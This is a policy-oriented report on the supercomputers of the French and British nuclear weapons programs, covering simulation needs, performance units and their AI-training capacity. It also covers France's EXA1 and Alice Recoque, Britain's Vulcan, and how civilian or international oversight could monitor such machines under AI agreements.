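# Nuclear-weapons-program supercomputers in France, Britain, Russia and India

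## Why nuclear weapons programs own supercomputers, and how their size is measured

Nuclear weapons laboratories have bought some of the world's fastest computers since the 1950s to calculate how warheads behave. Most nuclear-armed states stopped nuclear tests in the 1990s, and their laboratories now rely on these calculations for much of what they once learned from tests. France runs its machines at the military applications directorate (DAM) of its atomic energy commission, the CEA. Britain's are at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, Russia's at two institutes in the closed towns of Sarov and Snezhinsk, and India's at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and some defence laboratories.

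These machines have become a problem for AI policy because one built in 2025 may use the same processors that AI companies buy, whereas one from 2005 was useless for training a large AI model. Any agreement between governments to limit or monitor large-scale AI training would have to deal with computers whose owners refuse to disclose what they are used for. France publishes a fair amount about its machines, but the other three states publish little, and much of what outsiders know about theirs is old or second-hand.

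### What a weapons laboratory computes

The detonation of a modern warhead begins with an implosion, in which chemical explosives compress a piece of plutonium until a runaway chain reaction can occur. CEA's *Tera*, an official history of the French weapons computers, divides a weapon's operation into two phases, each requiring a different kind of mathematics.

No nuclear reactions take place in the first phase. The code solves the equations of hydrodynamics, which relate the density, velocity and energy of a moving material at every point. It also needs a model of how metal bends and yields under load, because the parts are still cool enough to have some strength. A computer cannot calculate values at every point in a continuous piece of metal, so programmers divide space into small cells and time into short steps, and the code calculates each step from the one before.

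The computation needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions and the fineness of the grid. If a problem is 1,000 cells across, a one-dimensional calculation has 1,000 cells, a two-dimensional one has a million and a three-dimensional one has a billion. Each added dimension multiplies the work by a thousand, which CEA equates to some fifteen years of progress in chips at the historical rate. Halving the cell size in three dimensions requires eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps. CEA illustrates the effect of cell size with a simulation of a conventional bomb exploding beside a building, with a virtual pressure sensor in a ground-floor corridor. The team ran it with cells of 8, 4, 2 and 1 centimetres. The calculated first shock was about right at 2 centimetres, but the second had still not converged at 1 centimetre. That last run had 7.23 billion cells and occupied a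 thirtieth of the laboratory's Tera1000 machine for a week.

In the second phase, nuclear reactions start and release neutrons and charged particles. These heat the material into a plasma, which emits and absorbs radiation. The code must now track populations of neutrons and photons by direction and energy as well as position. CEA estimates that with about a hundred directions and a hundred energy bands, each cell holds some ten thousand quantities. A mesh of a billion cells would therefore hold ten trillion numbers, requiring 80 terabytes of memory for a single instant.

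Both phases depend on data about materials: how pressure in plutonium varies with density and temperature, how opaque a hot plasma is to radiation, and how likely a neutron is to split a given nucleus. Laboratories also compute much of this data. CEA counts the plutonium calculation among its most demanding jobs. It also simulates, atom by atom, the spray of particles that flies off a metal surface when a shock wave reaches it. Simulating a billion atoms can take about a month on 28,000 processor cores.

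Warheads also age during their decades in service. Plutonium is radioactive, and each decay knocks atoms out of place and leaves a little helium inside the metal. Explosives and plastics degrade, and tritium, the heavy hydrogen that boosts the yield of many designs, decays by half about every twelve years. A laboratory has to judge whether an aged warhead will still work and whether it is still safe to handle. The changes are often small and asymmetric, so simulating them tends to require fine three-dimensional meshes.

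### What changed when testing stopped

An explosive test checked everything at once. Designers could use a rough formula for some property of a metal, tune it until the code matched the last few tests, and trust it for similar designs. Without tests, this is dangerous because nobody finds out when the tuned formula has stopped applying. The remedy is to calculate the property from more basic physics, which CEA notes takes considerably more computing.

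France carried out its last nuclear test on 27 January 1996, and Britain carried out its last on 26 November 1991, at the American site in Nevada. Both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, and ratified it on 6 April 1998. Russia inherited a moratorium from the Soviet Union, whose last test was in October 1990. It signed the treaty in 1996 and ratified it in 2000, but on 2 November 2023 Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification. Russia remains a signatory, and its officials said at the time that it would test only if the United States did so first. India has never signed the treaty, and objected during the negotiations that it set no timetable for nuclear disarmament. India last tested in May 1998 and has since kept to a voluntary moratorium. The treaty has not entered into force because 44 named states, including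 India, must all ratify it first.

The treaty bans nuclear explosions but doesn't limit computing, so France could legally continue its weapons work through simulation, which it made a national program in 1996. Besides maintaining old warheads, the French laboratory designs replacements for weapons reaching the end of their lives and guarantees them without new tests. Planners initially estimated that they needed 10,000 times more computing power within ten years. Chips that double in speed every eighteen months improve about a hundredfold in that time, so the rest had to come from machines with far more processors working in parallel, and from software rewritten to use them. In its history from around 2020, CEA put the total increase since the late 1990s at 500,000-fold.

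The program needs a lot of computing time as well as speed. The French laboratory keeps what it calls a guarantee standard, a chain of codes that covers every stage of a weapon's operation and incorporates everything the program has learned to date. Building a new standard takes thousands of simulations and about two years on one of the most powerful machines in the world. Designing and guaranteeing a weapon with it takes thousands more simulations. A machine on that schedule probably has less time for other work than its size suggests, although the same computers are also used for conventional defence, the detection of foreign nuclear tests and tsunami-warning studies.

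Simulation codes still have to be checked against experimental data. CEA checks its codes against records of past tests and results from two large facilities, the Epure X-ray facility and the Mégajoule laser. The four states differ greatly in how many tests they can draw on. By the usual counts, the Soviet Union conducted 715 tests, France 210 and Britain 45, while India has announced six explosions. More computing can make up for some of India's shortage of test data, but a fast code with little data to check it against may produce results that are more detailed but still wrong.

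### The units

A supercomputer's speed is the number of floating-point operations it performs per second. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. A petaflop/s is a million billion (10^15) operations per second, and an exaflop/s is a thousand times that.

People often quote a supercomputer's speed without saying whether they mean its theoretical peak or its Linpack score. The theoretical peak is calculated on paper. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, define it as the total number of operations that all the processors could complete in one clock tick. No program will ever exceed it. The Linpack score, which determines a machine's place in the TOP500 ranking, is measured by having the machine solve a huge set of linear equations and dividing the known number of operations by the time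 taken. America's El Capitan is the natural comparison for any weapons machine because it is used to maintain the US nuclear stockpile. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists it with a peak of 2.821 exaflop/s and a Linpack score of 1.809 exaflop/s, second in the world. TOP500 (2026) reported no change to the top ten in November.

Among the top ten machines on the current list, the Linpack score ranges from 51 per cent of peak, at Aurora in Illinois, to 82 per cent, at Fugaku in Japan. A machine bought as "100 petaflops", if that figure is its peak, could therefore score anywhere from about 50 to 80 petaflops on the test. TOP500's *About* says that no realistic application gets closer to a machine's peak than Linpack does, and that a rank shows only how well a machine solves linear equations.

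A computer's measured speed also depends on the precision of its arithmetic. TOP500 accepts only results in FP64, arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen significant digits. Physics codes mostly need that precision, because a simulation repeats its steps many thousands of times and small rounding errors can accumulate until they ruin the answer. AI training needs much less. It improves a model by making small adjustments to billions of parameters, and each adjustment is a rough estimate anyway, so 16-bit numbers (FP16), with about three significant digits, are mostly enough. Shorter numbers take less memory and circuitry, and chip designers have made heavy use of this. NVIDIA's H100, a standard AI chip from 2022, reaches 67 teraflop/s (trillions of operations per second) in FP64 and about 990 in FP16.

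The H100 is an accelerator, a chip that does many simple operations in parallel. An ordinary processor, or CPU, gains far less speed from lower precision. Its registers have a fixed width, so four 16-bit numbers fit in the space of one 64-bit number, and the gain is at most fourfold unless the chip has special matrix units. Most server CPUs from before the 2020s cannot do FP16 arithmetic, so they can only drop to 32-bit numbers, for a twofold gain.

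Two supercomputers that rank about the same by Linpack can differ by a factor of seven in their peak speed for AI training. A machine built from H100s with an FP64 peak of 100 petaflop/s would have about 1,500 of them and could reach nearly 1,500 petaflop/s in FP16. A machine with the same FP64 peak built from older CPUs would reach at most 200 petaflop/s in any format that AI training could use.

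The current world leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, shows the same effect. It has no separate accelerators and scored 2.198 exaflop/s on Linpack. On a related test that allows lower precision, it scored 7.92 exaflop/s, 3.6 times as much, and came fourth, which TOP500 attributes to its CPU-only design. Its processors do, however, contain matrix units, as *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026) describes. The large AI companies mostly don't enter the ranking. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that if they did, "this 'world's fastest' would not crack the top five" (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026).

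Policy documents commonly express AI capacity as a single number, using one of two measures. The H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 chip, which draft international agreements on AI set at 990 teraflop/s in FP16. Total Processing Performance (TPP), which comes from American export controls, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, using the number format that gives the highest result. An H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16, or 15,840. A chip with half the FP16 speed, 495 teraflop/s, has a TPP of 7,920 and counts as half an H100-equivalent, so a cluster of 2,000 such chips has a capacity of 1,000 H100-equivalents.

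TPP and FP16 speed can give different sizes for the kind of machine a weapons laboratory is likely to own. TPP multiplies speed by the number of bits in each operation, so it favors machines built for high precision. The older CPU machine above, at 100 petaflop/s in FP64, has a total TPP of 6.4 million, equal to about 400 H100s, but its usable speed for AI equals that of only about 200. A rule based on TPP would therefore overrate an old simulation machine, while one based on FP16 speed might miss it.

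Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and neither number measures it. It equals the machine's peak speed multiplied by the running time and by the share of peak speed that the software achieves, for which 40 per cent is a fair assumption. A thousand H100-equivalents running for thirty days at that rate perform about 10^24 operations, roughly three times what OpenAI used in 2020 to train GPT-3 and far short of what the largest models now use. A smaller machine can reach the same total by running for longer, so a limit on the size of computers can miss training runs that a limit on training compute would cover.

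### How outsiders find out

TOP500 is the best single source for the machines it lists. Each entry gives the manufacturer, site, processors and Linpack score. The entry for France's CEA-HE, which ranked 29th in 2026 at 90.79 petaflop/s, also includes the model of its NVIDIA chips and its power draw, so an outsider can estimate its AI capacity quite closely. But the entry gives the owner only as the CEA, which also does civil research, so another source is needed to connect the machine with weapons.

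Listing on TOP500 is voluntary. The owner or vendor submits the figures, and TOP500 checks them against other sources and contacts the sites for a random sample of systems. These checks make it fairly risky to submit a false entry, but not to leave a machine out. China stopped submitting in 2023, after years of American export controls, and insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that it was known to have several exascale-class systems that were not on the list. It submitted LineShine in June 2026, and Addison Snell, a supercomputing analyst, told Reuters he was surprised that it had done so at all. Governments enter machines when they want people to know about them, so a state's absence from the list is very weak evidence that it has nothing to enter. Older machines also drop off the list as faster ones arrive, though they may keep running for years.

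Vendors announce contracts with weapons laboratories because these are prestigious customers. Wilkie, in *French nuclear weapons blast European supercomputing towards exascale*, reported that the French company Atos had agreed to supply Tera1000, a 25-petaflop machine due by 2017. A first instalment in 2015 would match the laboratory's existing machine on a fifth of the electricity. The announcement did not make clear whether the 25 petaflops was a peak or a Linpack figure. Such announcements also describe plans, and the vendor has no particular reason to issue a correction if the customer later buys more or less. States that build their own machines, or buy from suppliers who prefer not to publicize their sales, produce no such announcements.

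Public tenders can be exact, since bidders need to know the memory, the power supply and the delivery date. But defence buyers can usually exempt sensitive purchases from publication, and the machine delivered may differ from the one requested. Engineers give conference talks about cooling, networks and software, often with real numbers, but leave out the weapons work and how busy the machine is.

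Official statements explain why the programs own supercomputers but give little detail about the machines. CEA's history is unusually detailed for the four states, but a weapons program wrote it about its own success. It is also out of date, since it describes the EXA1 machine, due in 2021, as still to come. Ministers' answers to parliaments and annual reports have the same problems to a lesser degree.

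Sanctions files, compiled by governments trying to block a laboratory's purchases, show what it tried to obtain and through whom. The American Entity List, for instance, names organisations that need a licence to receive US technology, and court cases against smugglers sometimes specify the chips and the quantities. These records rarely show what the laboratory has installed, and they include only the attempts that somebody noticed. For Russia and India, they get more weight than they deserve because there is so little other evidence.

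### Three meanings of civilian oversight

Civilian oversight of weapons computers can mean different things. One is oversight by parliament and its auditors, who approve budgets, question ministers and investigate late projects. They can learn that a computer exists and what it cost, but they can seldom find out what it has recently been used for.

A civil regulator is an agency with legal powers over a particular subject, such as safety, the environment or, more recently, AI. It may be able to enter a site and order changes, but only on that subject. A nuclear safety inspector who checks how a laboratory stores plutonium has no authority to inspect its computer hall, and the law an AI regulator enforces may exempt defence.

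The third sense is inspection by an international body under a treaty, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's visits to nuclear facilities. Only this kind gives other governments any assurance, because inspectors of the first two kinds report to the state that owns the machine. It is also the hardest kind to arrange at a weapons site, and no treaty now assigns inspectors to check a computer for AI training.

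The CEA is a public body that also works on energy and health, but a civilian agency can still run a weapons computer without any outside scrutiny.

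## France: the military applications directorate at Bruyères-le-Châtel

France's nuclear weapons program has its supercomputers at Bruyères-le-Châtel, a small town south of Paris, where the CEA's military applications directorate also designs warheads. The directorate makes and maintains the warheads for France's submarine-launched and air-launched missiles and is responsible for the reactors in the navy's submarines and aircraft carrier. In the 2022–23 session, its director, Vincenzo Salvetti, told the National Assembly's defence committee that it had about 5,100 employees. Three quarters of them worked on nuclear weapons and the Simulation program, which has replaced nuclear tests since 1996.

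### From Tera to EXA1

The directorate has replaced its main computer every four to seven years since 2001. The first four machines were called Tera, and the current one, EXA1, has two parts that arrived about three years apart. The speeds and ranks below come from TOP500's *Commissariat a l'Energie Atomique (CEA)*, a list of every machine the agency has entered at the site since the early 1990s.

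| Machine | Year | Builder | Main processors | Peak (petaflop/s) | Linpack (petaflop/s) | CEA's best rank with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tera-1 | 2001 | HP | Alpha CPUs | 0.005 | 0.004 | 4th, June 2002 |
| Tera-10 | 2005 | Bull | Intel CPUs | 0.064 | 0.053 | 5th, June 2006 |
| Tera-100 | 2010 | Bull | Intel CPUs | 1.25 | 1.05 | 6th, November 2010 |
| Tera-1000-2 | 2017 | Bull | Intel many-core CPUs | 23.4 | 12.0 | 14th, June 2018 |
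| EXA1-HF | 2021 | Bull | AMD CPUs | 31.8 | 23.2 | 14th, November 2021 |
| EXA1-HE | 2024 | Bull | NVIDIA Grace Hopper | 171.3 | 90.8 | 17th, June 2024 |

The agency's Linpack speed rose about 23,000-fold over these two decades, but its best rank fell from 4th to 29th, so France's weapons computers have gained speed more slowly than the world's largest machines. The list also shows that the 25 petaflops Atos promised for Tera1000 was a peak figure, because the machine's two main parts had a combined peak of 26 petaflops but scored just under 14 petaflops on Linpack.

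CEA's claim of a 500,000-fold increase since the late 1990s is harder to reproduce. The agency's fastest listed machine from 1997 had a peak of 0.11 teraflop/s, and Tera-1000-2 was about 200,000 times faster. CEA may have used a smaller computer as its baseline.

The American company HP built the first Tera machine, and the French company Bull built all the others. In the foreword to CEA's official history, *Tera La saga des supercalculateurs*, Salvetti explains that the program needed permanent and unhindered access to such machines, so the directorate designed them jointly with a French manufacturer. Bull's chief executive, Emmanuel Le Roux, traces the motive to the 1980s, when, he says, the United States stopped shipping supercomputers to the CEA and France turned to Bull (*French supercomputer maker Bull doubles output to boost Europe's AI ambitions*, a Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News,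 2026). That may explain the concern about access, but the dates don't fit his account well. The TOP500 list shows the CEA installing American Cray machines throughout the 1990s, and the weapons program was still buying American machines in 2001. The directorate and Bull both date their partnership from 2004.

Joint design has gone furthest in the interconnect, the network that links a supercomputer's processors. Each processor in a weapons simulation calculates one piece of the mesh and must exchange values with its neighbours at every time step, so a slow network leaves fast processors waiting. Tera-10 used a network from an outside supplier. Tera-1000-2 was the first of the line to use Bull's own network, BXI, and EXA1 has the second generation. CEA's *EXA* explains that BXI handles communications in its own hardware, leaving the processors free to calculate. This design is also useful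 for training large AI models across many chips, which depends on fast exchange between them.

The American companies Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have supplied the main chips for every machine since Tera-10. France has secured the assembly, the network and much of the software, but an American export ban would still stop it from buying a machine like EXA1. France also can't keep the size of its accelerator purchases entirely secret, because the American vendor knows what it shipped.

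Bull has changed hands during the partnership. Atos bought it in 2014 and later sold its machines under the name Eviden. The French state completed its purchase of the business, valued at up to €404 million, on 31 March 2026, and the name Bull returned. Bull's factory at Angers is the only one in Europe dedicated to supercomputers. An expansion in 2026 raised its output from six racks a month to 12, and output could reach 24 in 2027. EXA1-HE fills 28 racks, which the factory could now assemble in under three months if it had the chips.

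### EXA1-HF: what its different figures mean

EXA1 replaced Tera1000 between 2021 and 2024, according to exhibition panels about the test-ban treaty (CEA, 2026). Wiber (2025), in *CEA Supercomputing Complex Site Update*, slides for a meeting of supercomputer users, describes its older part, HF ("high frequency"), as intended for codes that need a short time to solution. These are presumably codes that don't divide easily among thousands of slower processors.

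Published speeds for HF range from 23.2 to 36 petaflop/s. The lowest is the Linpack score, which Atos (2021) described only as "computing power" in its launch announcement. Wiber's figure of 36 is the peak for 6,912 nodes, each a single server with two AMD processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. TOP500 lists a lower peak, 31.8, because its entry includes fewer processors.

The processor counts don't agree either. Wiber's nodes imply 13,824 processors, while CEA and Atos both give 12,960. A second TOP500 entry, CEA-HFi, which uses the same type of processor and has a peak of 2.9 petaflop/s, probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Together the two entries have 13,812 processors, 12 fewer than Wiber's total, and a combined peak of 34.7 petaflop/s, which is close to the 35 in CEA's *Defence computing facilities* and not far from Wiber's 36.

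HF is a large simulation machine whose nodes hold about 1,800 terabytes of memory, over twenty times what a billion-cell radiation calculation needs for a single instant. It is nearly irrelevant to AI. Its processors can't do FP16 arithmetic, and the whole partition could reach only about 70 petaflop/s with the 32-bit numbers they would have to use instead. About 70 H100 chips would match that rate in FP16, while HF draws five or six megawatts.

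### EXA1-HE: 2,688 AI-capable chips

The HE ("high efficiency") part consists of Grace Hopper superchips, each of which joins an NVIDIA Grace CPU to a Hopper GPU of the same design as the H100. Atos' *CEA and Eviden Launch Phase 2 of the EXA1 Supercomputer Program* (2024) announced its delivery in April of that year. Digitalisation World's *CEA and Eviden launch Phase 2 of the EXA1 Supercomputer Program* has the full text of the announcement, which gives 477 nodes, a peak of 104 petaflop/s and an expected Linpack score of about 60 petaflop/s. Wiber's figures from October 2025 are all higher: 672 nodes, a peak of 180 petaflop/s on the GPUs plus 9 on the CPUs, and a Linpack score of 90.79 petaflop/s.

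The directorate most likely added 195 nodes after the first delivery, since Wiber dates the partition to 2024–2025. That would have raised the peak by about 41 per cent, but the published peak rose by 73 per cent. The rest of the increase seems to come from a change in how the chips were rated. The April 2024 figures work out at about 55 teraflop/s per GPU and the later ones at 67, the H100's usual FP64 rating.

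Both calculations assume four superchips in each node, and three separate figures support that number:

- TOP500 credits the machine with 548,352 cores. It counts 204 for each superchip, 72 in the CPU and 132 in the GPU, which gives exactly 2,688 superchips, or four for each of the 672 nodes.
- A GPU peak of 180 petaflop/s divided among 2,688 chips is 67 teraflop/s each, as it should be.
- With one superchip per node, the machine's peak would be only 45 petaflop/s, half of what it actually scored on Linpack.

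EXA1-HE therefore has the capacity of about 2,700 H100s, or roughly 2.7 exaflop/s in FP16, and could repeat the training of GPT-3 in less than four days. Its AI capacity is about forty times HF's, but its FP64 peak is only five times as high. Accelerators' share of peak speed rose quickly, from under 2 per cent on Tera1000 in 2016, supplied by a small annex of NVIDIA chips, to about 80 per cent on EXA1 now.

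### Whether EXA1 does AI work

Most of the evidence that the directorate uses EXA1-HE for AI comes from NVIDIA, which sold it the chips. NVIDIA (2024) listed the machine among nine new Grace Hopper systems that would together provide 200 exaflop/s of "AI processing power". That total must be in a low-precision format, since EXA1-HE has an FP64 peak of only 0.18 exaflop/s. NVIDIA also had a strong incentive to present a customer's simulation machine as an AI one. According to the launch announcement, the machine was meant to serve the Simulation program. Wiber gives its purpose as energy efficiency, meaning the least energy for each finished job. CEA's web page on EXA1 mentions the accelerators and the speed but not AI.

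The directorate may still use AI. Physicists elsewhere train neural networks, usually small ones, to replace slow parts of a simulation, and the directorate has very probably tried this too. But a weapons laboratory also has good reason to buy GPUs for physics alone, because they do more FP64 arithmetic per watt than CPUs. The purchase of 2,688 superchips therefore shows that the directorate could train a fairly large general-purpose model, but is weak evidence that it does.

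Wiber does document one use of AI at the site, in running the computing centre. A new statistics cluster collects data from across the centre, including from tools that analyse running jobs, and passes it to AI modules in a control platform called Kraken, which can act on it automatically. The data may matter more than the AI to anyone who wants to check a secret computer, because the operators already collect some of the records that an inspector would ask for first, though these may be classified.

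The armed forces ministry has also pursued its own classified AI machine, so EXA1 may not be the obvious place to train French military models. Ruitenberg (2024) reported the plan that June in *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI*.

CEA does not appear to have announced a successor to EXA1. CEA's *News 2026* (2026) covers conferences, a presidential visit and a new quantum computer, but does not mention a replacement. One should be due fairly soon, since a supercomputer typically lasts five to seven years, according to Leroy's *Bull fabrique les supercalculateurs qui feront tourner l'IA de demain* (2026), and HF turns five at the end of 2026. Salvetti also promised an "exascale-class" machine during the 2020s. CEA now applies that label to EXA1, but its parts have a combined peak of about 225 petaflop/s, less than a quarter of an exaflop/s. A successor that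 reached a full exaflop/s with GPUs would probably have several times EXA1's capacity for AI, and an agreement signed in the late 2020s would more likely have to deal with that successor than with EXA1.

### Four computing centres and one team

EXA1 is one of four computing centres at Bruyères-le-Châtel run by the same division of the CEA, which makes it harder to regulate than if it stood alone. The four centres serve the weapons program, defence companies, industry in general, and academic research. Wiber describes them as providing specialised services on top of common methods and tools.

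The centre for defence companies (CCMD, from its French initials) opened in 2022 and has four industrial partners. The CEA already had a shared centre for industry, but some members wanted to run more confidential calculations than its rules allowed, so the agency built a separate one with tighter security and the same components as EXA1. CEA's *CCMD* gives its power as approximately 2 petaflop/s, but this counts only the CPUs and so understates the centre's capacity for AI. Wiber lists another 48 nodes with four NVIDIA A100s each. The A100 is the generation before the H100 and has a little under a third of its FP16 speed, so these 192 chips equal about 60 H100s. That is a small cluster by commercial standards, but it provides nearly all of the centre's capacity for AI.

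The general industrial centre, CCRT, serves 23 French companies. Its machine, Topaze, has about 300 A100s, equivalent to about 95 H100s. In 2025 the centre was preparing to buy a larger replacement, and Wiber gives growing demand for AI training as one reason.

The academic centre is about to become by far the largest. Its main machine is now Joliot-Curie, which has a peak of 22 petaflop/s. The replacement, Alice Recoque, will be Europe's second exascale supercomputer and is expected to exceed 1 exaflop/s on Linpack. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, is buying it with France, the Netherlands and Greece. The cost is €554 million, including five years of operation, according to *EuroHPC JU and the Jules Verne consortium selected Eviden* (2025) from GENCI, the French agency that provides computing to academic researchers.

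One of Alice Recoque's declared purposes is training large AI models. Its main partition has 94 racks of AMD's MI430X GPUs, and each GPU has 432 gigabytes of fast memory. GENCI announced that the machine will have more AI processing power than "the leading supercomputers in the world today", but the announcement's technical notes limit this to "some of" them. Outsiders can't convert its capacity to H100-equivalents without the number of GPUs, but Alice Recoque should have several times the capacity of EXA1.

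Alice Recoque was arriving in late 2026 but was not yet working. CEA's *Exascale computing and Alice Recoque at TGCC* reports that installation is under way and that researchers will have access in 2027. In October, Reuters reported that Bull would deliver the machine in stages from the end of the year. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), published on 16 November, gives 2027 for its arrival. These dates are compatible if EuroHPC means the finished system. The TOP500 list published the same day had no new machine in its top ten, where a completed Alice Recoque would have appeared.

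To prepare the building, the CEA added 24 megawatts of electrical capacity to the existing 12, installed a 20-megawatt warm-water cooling loop, and put 67 piles under the machine room to support the heavier racks. Alice Recoque should use less than 15 megawatts, so much of the new supply is spare. EXA1-HE, the weapons machine, probably draws about two megawatts. Ordinary fluctuations in Alice Recoque's power use could easily hide a change of that size from anyone trying to monitor EXA1-HE through a meter on the whole site.

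### Where a military exemption would end

Many proposals for AI agreements would treat military computers differently from civil ones. At Bruyères-le-Châtel, it is unclear where that line would run.

An exemption for military sites might cover Alice Recoque. CEA's history places the academic centre in a technology park beside the weapons centre, but its page on the new machine gives the location as the directorate's own site. An exemption for military operators would probably cover it too, since the directorate's staff run the supercomputers there. Either exemption would let France use a much smaller weapons computer to justify exempting an exascale machine partly meant for AI. France would have little motive to do this because it shares the machine with other European governments, but another state could copy the arrangement with a machine it did not share.

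Exempting computers by owner or by use works better for Alice Recoque than for CCMD. EuroHPC and its partners own Alice Recoque and will allocate time on it through published calls for projects. CCMD's users are private companies, and their work is classified but not necessarily nuclear. A company could train a military AI model there, and whether the exemption applied would depend on whether the agreement protected only nuclear secrets or all defence work.

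The academic machine isn't entirely civil either. GENCI's list of sectors for the French AI program built around it includes cybersecurity and defence. Leroy writes that Alice Recoque and LUMI-AI, a similar machine in Finland, will serve simulations linked to nuclear deterrence. This is probably a mistake, since neither the CEA nor GENCI mentions such a use and France is very unlikely to send warhead calculations to Finland. The CEA built CCMD because a shared industrial machine wasn't secure enough for confidential work, so it would hardly run warhead codes on a computer with remote users from all over Europe. The directorate's scientists could still use Alice Recoque for unclassified physics relevant to weapons, such as how metals behave under shock.

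Sharing one team also has an advantage for inspection. The CEA runs both EXA1 and Alice Recoque with its own administration software, Ocean, and both machines use versions of Bull's network. A monitoring method that the CEA had tried on Alice Recoque, the academic machine, would therefore need less work to run on EXA1, the secret one, though the different GPUs would require some changes. The directorate might reasonably object that inspectors would learn how the weapons computer is administered and where it is vulnerable. However, the CEA already publishes some of the software it runs there, such as its container and storage tools, as open source.

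### Who oversees the directorate

The armed forces ministry is the directorate's customer. A hearing record from the Assemblée nationale's 2017–18 session describes an arrangement dating from 1961 in which the ministry commissions the weapons and the directorate manages the projects on its behalf and carries them out. Ministers can presumably find out what EXA1 runs if they ask, but they want the warheads and care whether the computer delivers the calculations on time.

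Parliament controls the directorate's budget. In 2019 the directorate's head told the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale that just over 90 per cent of its deterrence budget came from programme 146, the budget line for military equipment. Total spending in 2018 was about €1.5 billion. Members question the director in hearings whose records are public, and the committee reports on the budget line every year. Members can therefore follow the Simulation program's costs and delays, but they have little reason to ask about a computer's workload if it arrived on schedule and within budget.

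The Court of Audit, which examines the accounts and management of public bodies, can audit the CEA, including its military side. Auditors could ask whether the directorate needed a machine of this size and whether it stood idle, questions that relate more directly to how the machine is used than anything in a budget report. They would still be assessing value for money, and they omit defence secrets from their published findings.

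A separate authority, whose head answers to the ministers for defence and industry, oversees nuclear safety at defence sites. The civil nuclear regulator has no power over these sites. The defence authority's inspectors enter weapons sites to check radiation, nuclear materials and the risk of accidents. If the directorate trained a large AI model on EXA1-HE, it would break no rule that this authority enforces.

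So several French institutions could learn that such a training run had taken place, but none of them is responsible for looking for one. Outside the directorate, engineers at Bull, who help maintain the machine and now work for the French state, would be best placed to notice.

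## Britain: the Atomic Weapons Establishment

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs and makes Britain's nuclear warheads and runs its supercomputers at Aldermaston in Berkshire. Its roughly 9,000 staff maintain the Mk4A warhead on the navy's Trident missiles and are designing a replacement called Astraea. The UK government's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise 2025 Annual Update to Parliament* describes Astraea as the first British warhead developed since underground testing ended, and lists supercomputing among the methods that will substitute for testing. But the newest publicly described supercomputer at Aldermaston dates from November 2019, three months before the government committed to Astraea.

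### The known machines

| Year | Machine | Builder | Main processors | Announced speed (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | XT3 | Cray | AMD CPUs | 0.014 peak, 0.012 Linpack |
| 2014 | Three ICE X systems | SGI | not announced | not announced |
| 2017 | Sequana X1000 | Atos (Bull) | not announced | 4.3 peak |
| 2017 | Unnamed system | IBM | Power8 CPUs | not announced |
| 2019 | Vulcan | Cray | AMD CPUs | "more than 7" |

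The XT3's figures come from TOP500, which ranked it 31st in June 2006. France's Tera-10, fifth on the same list, scored about 3.6 times as much on Linpack. The later rows rely on vendors' announcements and trade news, which give less detail. *UK Atomic Weapons Establishment launches SGI Supercomputer* (Alsop, 2014) reported that the three SGI systems had passed their acceptance tests, but gave no speeds.

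The table almost certainly has gaps. Andy Herdman, AWE's head of high-performance computing, told insideHPC in 2017 that AWE had worked with Atos since 2010, so it probably had an earlier Bull machine. StorageNewsletter reported another AWE order from SGI, for a variant called ICE X M-Cell. The only source for the IBM system is one sentence in DCD, a trade publication on data centres. IBM sold Power8 servers both with and without NVIDIA GPUs, so AWE may have owned some accelerators by 2017, but public sources don't confirm this or rule it out.

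Vulcan is the best documented of the recent machines. Cray's announcement, which HPCwire (2019) published in full, specifies AMD's EPYC 7542, an ordinary 32-core server CPU, and lists no accelerators. Each chip has an FP64 peak of about 1.5 teraflop/s, so a 7-petaflop/s machine would need about 4,700 of them. Cray did not make clear whether the 7 petaflop/s was a peak or a Linpack figure. If it was a Linpack figure, and Vulcan is about as efficient as France's EXA1-HF, the peak would be nearer 10 petaflop/s, which would take about 6,500 chips.

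Cray's chief executive said that Vulcan would bring AI and analytics into the same workload as simulation. Cray routinely made this claim when selling its Shasta range, but Vulcan's hardware offers little evidence for it. Like EXA1-HF, Vulcan would have to train models with 32-bit numbers, at 14 to 19 petaflop/s. Between 14 and 19 H100 chips could do the same work, a range that includes the 16-chip threshold in some draft AI agreements. Isambard-AI, a civil machine at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 of the same Grace Hopper superchips as France's EXA1-HE, according to HPE's announcement *UK Government invests £225m to create UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* (2023). That gives it roughly 300 to 400 times Vulcan's capacity for AI.

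Vulcan is also small for a weapons computer. France's Tera-1000-2, two years older, had a peak of 23.4 petaflop/s, and America's Sierra scored 94.6 petaflop/s on Linpack. Bill Goldstein, then director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told DCD in 2019 that American computers had lacked the power to simulate weapons in three dimensions quickly and accurately enough. Livermore was buying a faster machine, El Capitan, to make such simulations routine. Britain has only one type of warhead in service, so it has fewer calculations to run, but each is presumably about as hard as an American one. AWE must therefore have run fewer or coarser three-dimensional simulations than Livermore wanted, unless it had help or a larger, unannounced machine.

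### Whether Vulcan has a successor

AWE chose Vulcan for its total cost over five years. If Cray installed it in 2020, those five years ended in 2025. No vendor, minister or official document appears to have named a replacement, and no purchase of accelerators for Aldermaston is public.

The best evidence of a replacement is a job advertisement, AWE's *High Performance Computing Project Manager*, for someone to oversee the installation of a new supercomputing system and bring it into service. The manager would deal with suppliers and a construction team, and experience of data halls and factory acceptance tests would be useful. This suggests a large machine, though the advertisement does not mention its size, builder or chips. The job board dates the listing to 17 December 2025, but it still carries AWE's *HPC Systems Administrator*, which had a closing date in August 2024. The project manager's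 advertisement may be equally old, in which case the new machine could already be running.

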